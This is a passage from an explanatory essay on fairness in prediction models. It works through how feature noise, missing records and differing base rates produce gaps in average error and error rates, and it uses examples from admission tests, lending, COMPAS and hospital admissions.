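The model receives only X = X\* + U, where the noise U averages zero and is unrelated to X\* or group membership. Let k be the share of the variance of X that is signal, calculated over both groups together:

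k = Var(X\*) / (Var(X\*) + Var(U))

The noise adds to the variance of X but not to its covariance with Y, so least squares gives a slope of bk instead of b. The fitted line still passes through the overall averages. If a group's average X\* is m units above the overall average, its average outcome is bm above the overall average, but its average prediction is only bkm above. The group's average error is therefore −b(1 − k)m, and subtracting one group's error from the other's gives

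τ = −b(1 − k) × D

where D is the protected group's average X\* minus the other group's. With b = 1, k = 0.8 and D = 2, the gap is −0.4. If the groups are equal in size, the model underpredicts by 0.2 for the protected group, which has the higher average, and overpredicts by 0.2 for the other.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, proved this for any number of features and noted that unlimited data does not help. A noisy feature is not group-sufficient, because a high score is more likely to be luck in a group with a low average. In their example, the first group has an average of 1, the second has an average of 4, the first is twice as large, and k is 8/11. The model then overpredicts by 0.27 for the first group and underpredicts by 0.55 for the second.

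Adding group membership as an input removes this gap but treats similar people differently. In the same example, two people from different groups with the same noisy score would receive predictions 1.8 apart. If the groups later become alike, this difference persists for a while because the older training data still reflect the old averages, whereas the gap in the model without group membership disappears as soon as the averages are equal.

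Khani and Liang suggest measuring a feature repeatedly to estimate the noise. If k is known, a modeller can divide the fitted slope by k and keep the line going through the overall averages. In the simple case above, this removes the gap without using group membership. However, individual predictions then depend more on luck, and the average squared error is multiplied by 1/k, a rise of 25 per cent when k is 0.8.

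They also added noise to three real datasets. The gap in average error grew where the groups had different averages, as in data on crime in American communities, but not between men and women in a law school dataset, where the averages were similar.

### Why admission tests overpredict some students' grades

An admission test is a noisy measure of how well prepared a student is. If Black students arrive less well prepared on average, for instance because their schools were worse, the formula predicts that a common regression line will overpredict their college grades. Cleary found this at one of her three colleges. Aguinis and Culpepper report in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* that most older studies found the same, and that Mattern and Patterson (2013) consistently found it in data from 177 institutions.

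By Cleary's criterion, the test is then biased in favour of Black students. But noise in the scores would produce this result even if race made no difference to the scores of equally prepared students. Noise makes predictions too low for well-prepared students of any race and too high for badly prepared ones, and the average error differs between the groups only because they contain different proportions of each. Giving the model race as an input would correct the average errors, but a well-prepared Black student would get a lower prediction than a white student with the same score.

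Researchers also dispute the finding itself. A 2010 simulation study by Aguinis and colleagues concluded that the usual statistical procedure tends to show overprediction where there may be none, and to miss differences between groups in the slope relating scores to grades. In 2016 they reanalysed Mattern and Patterson's published data and found that the kind of bias varied between colleges by more than differences in sample size and similar factors could explain. Dahlke and Sackett replied in 2022, using a new measure, that the bias is small and consists of overprediction for minority students.

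Researchers disagree even about whether ability tests underpredict or overpredict the job performance of Hispanic applicants. Berry and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the tests often underpredict it, while Sackett and colleagues found overprediction in 2023. The disagreement is partly about how to correct for missing data, since employers have performance records only for the people they hired.

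Aguinis and Culpepper complain that this debate has neglected causes, which affect what a college should do. Noise requires a more reliable test, whereas a missing variable, such as the quality of a student's high school, requires better features. And if instructors give Black students lower grades than their work deserves, a test that correctly predicted their achievement would appear to overpredict it.

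### Records that are missing for one group

Government agencies often know more about people who rely on public services. An American county can see whether a parent on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, has had mental health treatment. It often has no such data for privately insured parents, and then records a zero, as it would for a parent who had no treatment. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies how this affects predictions.

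Researchers used one county's birth records to predict which newborn children the authorities would remove from their families within three years. When they set the behavioural health data of all privately insured mothers to zero, the model selected Medicaid families about 10 per cent more often. The real effect of missing records may be larger, since the original data probably already lacked many of the privately insured mothers' treatments. Selection isn't always harmful, because the programme they imitated offers families voluntary support, but a similar score can also lead to an investigation.

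Under-reporting affects both how the model is trained and what it predicts. During training, the model gives the incomplete feature less weight and shifts some of that weight to other features correlated with it. At prediction time, people with missing records appear to be at lower risk than they are. In Akpinar and colleagues' experiments, the group with missing records usually had fewer high-risk predictions, though in theory it can have more if the features are related in unusual ways.

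Dropping the incomplete features did not solve the problem. In the birth data it reversed the difference between Medicaid and other families, and when the programme was small it increased the selection of Black families. The usual methods for missing data also fail, because they only work when the missing entries can be identified. When Akpinar and colleagues treated every zero in a dataset on reoffending as missing and filled it in, they also gave previous convictions to people who had none.

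The paper's own method requires knowing how often each group's records are complete. Suppose 20 per cent of privately insured parents have had treatment and the files show half of these cases. Then 10 per cent have a recorded treatment, and of the 90 per cent with a zero, one in nine was treated. The best replacement for a zero in this group is therefore 0.11, while a zero for a Medicaid parent with complete records can stay. In tests with artificial under-reporting, combining this replacement with a corresponding correction during training considerably reduced the differences in selection, with almost no loss of accuracy.

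The share of complete records could come from outside data, such as private insurance claims. Akpinar and colleagues also describe a way to estimate it from the incomplete data, but the method works only if records go missing at random within each group. It would fail if, for instance, people with severe illnesses were more likely to pay for treatment privately.

### Checking the records

As the salary example showed, biased records alone can't reveal their own bias. The most direct remedy is to predict something closer to the real outcome. Healthcare Dive quotes Obermeyer and colleagues' suggestion to "simply predict a measure of health", such as the number of active chronic conditions. A better label may be too expensive to collect for everyone, but a sample can be enough to test a model. If the recording mistakes on individual loans had a standard deviation of $1,000, the lender could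 check 200 loans from each group and estimate the difference in average mistakes with a standard error of $100. A $300 bias would then be fairly easy to detect.

Comparing several labels takes less work, and it revealed the problem with health costs. If a model treats the groups equally on one label and unequally on another, at least one of the labels is probably misleading. The comparison doesn't show which one, and it misses any bias that the labels share. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs at least one label the analyst already has reason to trust, and they leave open what to do without one.

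For reoffending there may be no such label, because unreported crimes do not appear in official records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend simulating the real outcome under a range of plausible assumptions and checking whether the choice of features depends on those assumptions. It did in their arrest data, so a court using such a model would have to defend an assumption about how policing relates to crime that the arrest records cannot confirm.

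## Why equal average errors do not give equal error rates

Even a lender that knew every applicant's exact risk of default could refuse good borrowers more often in one group than in the other. Its predictions would have the same average error in both groups. The difference in refusals arises when the lender turns the risks into yes-or-no decisions, a step that Fu and colleagues leave out of their analysis.

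### Correct risks and one cutoff

Suppose every applicant has a risk of either 20 or 80 per cent. The lender knows which, and refuses everyone above 50 per cent. Each group has 1,000 applicants:

| | Other group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 20% risk | 500 | 800 |
| Applicants with an 80% risk | 500 | 200 |
| Average predicted risk | 50% | 32% |
| Share who would default | 50% | 32% |
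| Refused, among those who would repay | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (5.9%) |
| Accepted, among those who would default | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% |

The average error is zero in both groups, but the error rates differ. The *false negative rate*, the share of defaulters whom the lender accepts, is two and a half times as high in the protected group as in the other group. The *false positive rate*, the share refused among people who would repay, is more than three times as high in the other group.

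The lender refuses everyone above the same risk cutoff, and in each group one in five of those refused would have repaid. The groups differ only in the share of people above the cutoff, which is a fifth of the protected group and half of the other group. Applicants who would repay are therefore more likely to be refused if they are in the other group. In the protected group, most people are below the cutoff, and half of the defaults come from these approved applicants.

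Here the protected group has the lower false positive rate because it has the lower default rate. If its default rate were higher than the other group's, its good borrowers would be refused more often, which is the usual complaint.

### The base rate and the two error rates

The best-known complaint of this kind concerns COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica studied its use in Broward County, Florida. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains that ProPublica treated scores of 5 and above as "high risk" and found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants had received such scores almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score had equal *precision*, meaning that about the same share of high-risk defendants reoffended in each group.

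Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why they go together. For any yes-or-no prediction in a group with base rate p,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

One can derive this by counting. The model correctly flags a share p × (1 − false negative rate) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision false ones, so multiplying the two gives the false flags as a share of the group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group without the outcome, gives the false positive rate.

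In the lender's case, precision is 80 per cent in both groups. The identity gives 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the other group and 0.32/0.68 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.5 = 0.059 for the protected group, as in the table.

If precision is equal between two groups but their base rates differ, then the false positive rate, the false negative rate or both must differ. In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, these base rates would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

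A calibrated score can have different precision in two groups, because the people above the cutoff may have higher risks in one group than in the other. Its error rates could therefore be equal at some cutoff by coincidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a more typical example, with a calibrated score and groups with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. At a cutoff of 50 per cent, precision is similar (73.1 and 68.5 per cent), but the false positive rates are 26.7 and 9.3 per cent, and the false negative rates are 28.2 and 52.6 per cent.

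Lowering the second group's cutoff to 30 per cent brings its error rates to 26.9 and 26.6 per cent, close to the first group's. But by the identity, only about 54 per cent of the people flagged in the second group would then have the outcome. Also, someone with a 40 per cent risk would be flagged in the second group but not in the first.

### Why no choice of score avoids the conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, without any cutoff. They consider three conditions:

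- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The lender's risks meet only the calibration condition. Borrowers who would repay have an average risk of 24 per cent in the protected group and 32 per cent in the other group. Among borrowers who would default, the averages are 50 and 68 per cent.

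Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the features allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. They also show that a score can nearly meet all three only if one of these cases nearly holds. They assume group-sufficient features, but this does not limit the result, since the features may include group membership.

A zero group error gap is enough to produce the conflict, even without calibration. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y that of people with it, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. A group with base rate p then has an average score of x + p(y − x), so the gap is

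τ = (p₁ − p₀)(y − x − 1)

where p₁ and p₀ are the base rates of the protected and the other group. If these differ, τ is zero only when y − x = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone with the outcome must then have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. The property that Fu and colleagues prove for a correctly specified model thus excludes equal average scores among people with the same outcome, except in the same two cases.

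When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, for instance by assigning everyone the base rate, but an informative score may not. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) give a numerical version of an example by the philosopher Brian Hedden in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*. There are two rooms of 20 people. In the first, ten people have a 90 per cent chance of committing a crime and ten have a 10 per cent chance. In the second, ten have a 60 per cent chance and ten have a 40 per cent chance. The base rate is 50 per cent in both rooms, but with a cutoff of 50 per cent, the false positive rate is 10 per cent in the first room and 40 per cent in the second.

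Accuracy also differs, at 90 per cent in the first room and 60 per cent in the second, because the irreducible error is larger for people in the second room. The lender was equally accurate for both groups only because risks of 20 and 80 per cent are equally uncertain.

### What ordinary training favours

Kleinberg and colleagues show what is impossible, and Liu and colleagues show which side of the conflict ordinary training ends up on. They prove two bounds in terms of a model's *excess*, its average squared error beyond that of the best prediction from the features and group membership together:

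calibration gap ≤ 4 × √excess

separation gap ≥ noise × spread − 2 × √excess

The *calibration gap* is the average distance between a person's score and the frequency of the outcome among members of their group with that score. The *separation gap* measures the departure from equalised odds, using average scores instead of error rates. It compares the average score of people with a given outcome in one group with the average score of everyone with that outcome. The *noise* is the share of the outcome's variance that even the best prediction leaves unexplained. The *spread* is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate.

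For the lender, the overall default rate is 41 per cent, and each group's rate differs from it by 9 percentage points. The noise is 0.66, so the bound on the separation gap is 0.66 × 0.09, or about 0.06. The lender's exact risks have an excess of zero. Their separation gap is 0.06, which matches the bound, and more data cannot reduce it.

The bounds are weaker for models further from the best one. With an excess of 0.0001, the calibration gap is at most 0.04 and the separation gap is at least 0.04. Once the excess passes about 0.0009, which is small compared with the irreducible error of 0.16 in this example, the lower bound on the separation gap falls below zero and no longer guarantees a gap.

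The results hold for squared error and, with slightly different constants, for the loss that logistic regression minimises. As the earlier decomposition implies, the excess loss is small only if the model is flexible enough, there is enough data, and the features either are nearly group-sufficient or reveal group membership. Redundant encoding can therefore help to calibrate a model.

Their experiments on the Adult income data agree with the theory. They trained logistic regressions on growing numbers of records and repeated this ten times. As the training set grew, actual outcomes for people with the same score differed less between groups, and for race the difference approached zero. The separation gap did not shrink. Giving the model fewer features or restricting its weights more increased the difference in outcomes at the same score. Nobody knows the best possible prediction on real data,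 so the experiments can confirm the direction of the effect but not the size of the bounds.

### Emergency admissions with and without race

In a hospital study, average errors and error rates appear to move in opposite directions. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, used 376,211 visits to the emergency department of a Boston hospital. They trained neural networks to predict which patients the hospital would admit from what staff know at triage, such as the main complaint, age and vital signs. They built one version with race and one without. *Sensitivity* is the true positive rate, and *specificity* is one minus the false positive rate.

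| Patients | Share admitted | Sensitivity, without race | Sensitivity, with race | Specificity, without race | Specificity, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.5% | 0.647 | 0.654 | 0.829 | 0.821 |
| Black | 28.4% | 0.535 | 0.432 | 0.886 | 0.929 |
| Hispanic | 25.1% | 0.489 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.943 |
| Asian | 31.1% | 0.580 | 0.545 | 0.899 | 0.911 |

The model's overall accuracy was 0.768 with or without race. Both versions were generally well calibrated for every group, although they overestimated the highest risks. A check of accuracy and calibration would therefore have shown little difference between them. But the figures imply that adding race led to about 735 more missed admissions and 774 fewer false alarms across the 25,073 visits by Black patients in the test data.

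Adding race lowered the predicted probability of admission by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for white patients. The hospital evidently admitted Black and Hispanic patients less often than white patients with similar recorded features. If the model with race was right on average for each group, the model without it overpredicted admissions for Black patients and underpredicted them for white patients. Adding race would then have removed a gap of about 5 points in average error between these two groups, but the difference in their sensitivity doubled from 11 to 22 points.

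Licoppe and colleagues warn that the lower sensitivity could lead to missed or delayed admissions. A lower cutoff could probably recover part of the lost sensitivity, but it would cause more false alarms. More seriously, admission is a human decision, so it may be a biased label for medical need, and neither calibration nor sensitivity would reveal that bias. The data also don't show whether the doctor or the patient made the decision. The study therefore doesn't show which version is closer to what patients needed.

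### The case for following actual risk

Fu and colleagues call a model with no group error gap "unbiased (or fair)". The strongest support for this view comes from people who think decisions should depend on risk alone. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cutoff to everybody. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a judge should detain defendants whose risk is at least 50 per cent, whatever their group.

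On this view, unequal error rates are not evidence of unfair treatment. They depend on everyone on either side of the cutoff, whereas discrimination would mean giving one group a different cutoff. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. False positive rates can also fall for bad reasons. If the police arrested many more Black people for minor drug offences and judges released them as low-risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall, because the group would include more people who were not detained.

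Corbett-Davies and Goel also show that equalising error rates can do harm. Suppose that a 25 per cent risk is the right cutoff for detention in the Broward County data. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is then to set the cutoff at 17 per cent for white defendants and 31 per cent for Black defendants. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, but its argument requires this order.) Some white defendants would be detained when their risk does not justify it, and some high-risk Black defendants would be released. Because most violent crime is committed by someone the victim knows, the harm from these releases would fall largely on Black communities.

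The lender faces a similar choice. The most accurate way to equalise both of its error rates is to randomly refuse 8 per cent of low-risk applicants in the protected group and randomly accept about a third of high-risk applicants in the other group. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 13.5 per cent and a false negative rate of 46 per cent, but accuracy falls from 80 per cent to 76 per cent in the protected group and to 70 per cent in the other group.

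In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object that many fairness methods achieve equality by making some people worse off without helping anyone, which they call "levelling down". Instead of requiring equality, they propose minimum standards for error rates, such as a lowest acceptable sensitivity for every group in cancer screening. They argue that developers should meet these standards by improving results for any group below the minimum.

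### The case against calling it fair

Opponents begin with the people who were wrongly refused or detained. Chouldechova considers a policy under which high-risk defendants receive a longer sentence. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If those rates were the lender's 20 and 5.9 per cent and the extra time were a year, people who would not have reoffended would serve 1.7 months more on average in the group with the higher rate.

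Lazar Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, explains how individuals come to bear their group's uncertainty even when the model ignores group membership. Suppose that a score is the best possible prediction of people's ability to repay, and that it captures a share γ of the variance in that ability within each group. If ability and score follow normal distributions, people with true ability t in a group with average ability μ have an average score of

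γt + (1 − γ)μ

If γ is 0.5 and the two groups' average abilities are 0 and −1, people with an ability of 1 have an average score of 0.5 in the first group and 0 in the second. The less information the features contain about individuals, the more the scores depend on the group's average.

Defenders of a common cutoff can answer that nobody knows a person's true ability, or who will repay, at the time of the decision. The lender treats people who look equally risky alike, whatever their group. Hedden's example of the rooms supports this answer, since few people would call it unfair for one room to have a higher false positive rate than the other. Di Bello and colleagues reply that rooms are arbitrary, whereas race can affect a person's income and neighbourhood and, through them, the prediction. They object to unequal risks of error only when a protected characteristic causes them. They developed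 this principle for criminal trials and leave open whether it applies elsewhere.

Equal error rates would not show that decisions are unbiased either. Di Bello and colleagues describe prosecutors who bring weak cases against Black defendants and a jury that is also biased against them. The weak cases add many obviously innocent Black defendants, whom even this jury acquits. The share of innocent defendants convicted can then be the same for both races, even though the jury treats each Black defendant more harshly.

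Better information can reduce the conflict. Lazar Reich used an American household survey to predict who would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. When the only features were assets, debts and income, less-educated people who paid were less likely than more-educated people who paid to be classed as creditworthy, at every cutoff. Using much richer data for the less-educated group raised that group's share of correctly accepted applicants at many cutoffs, without giving the group an easier standard. But such data cost money, and they help less when a lender accepts most applicants.

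Another objection is that an accurate prediction can carry past injustice forward. In Broward County, 21 per cent of Black and 12 per cent of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that such differences are a product of past discrimination, but think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for identifying them accurately. This answers objections to the prediction itself, but not to how it is used. A bank that refuses people loans because their families could never build up wealth helps to keep them poor, however accurate its model is. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this and suggest that a bank might justifiably set different lending standards to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

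Accuracy is not a complete defence in law either. *Statistical discrimination* means using a protected attribute because it predicts something, as when insurers charge men more for car insurance. Under the American constitution, government decisions based on race or sex are suspect even when the attribute is predictive. Courts sometimes accept accuracy as a justification. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved a risk score that took account of sex. A score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. On COMPAS, which ignores sex, women who score 7 reoffend about as often as men who score 5.

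### What a zero gap can establish

Equal average errors are not enough to call a model "free of bias", even if one accepts that decisions should follow risk. Suppose the lender ignored everything except group membership and gave each applicant their group's average risk, which is 32 per cent for the protected group and 50 per cent for the other. Its average error would be zero in both groups, and its scores would be calibrated. With a cutoff of 40 per cent, it would accept everyone in the protected group and refuse everyone in the other, including the half whose real risk is 20 per cent. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about a bank that judges applicants only by their neighbourhood. Their defence of accurate prediction depends on the model using all the available information about individuals, and a zero gap in average error does not show that it has.

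A nonzero gap can also mislead. Personnel psychologists have long compared regression lines, using Cleary's method, to decide whether an employment test is biased. In *Not Seeing Clearly With Cleary*, Meade and Tonidandel (2010) argue that their profession relies too much on this method, that it depends on many unstated assumptions, and that a difference between the lines is not enough to show that the test is flawed. They add that removing such differences may be impossible in some cases and undesirable in others. The effects of noisy scores and biased grades described earlier support their argument. Someone who uses the criterion can reply that a consistent error still matters to the people it affects, even if the test did not cause it. If the underlying records are sound, "equally accurate on average" would describe a zero gap better than "fair".
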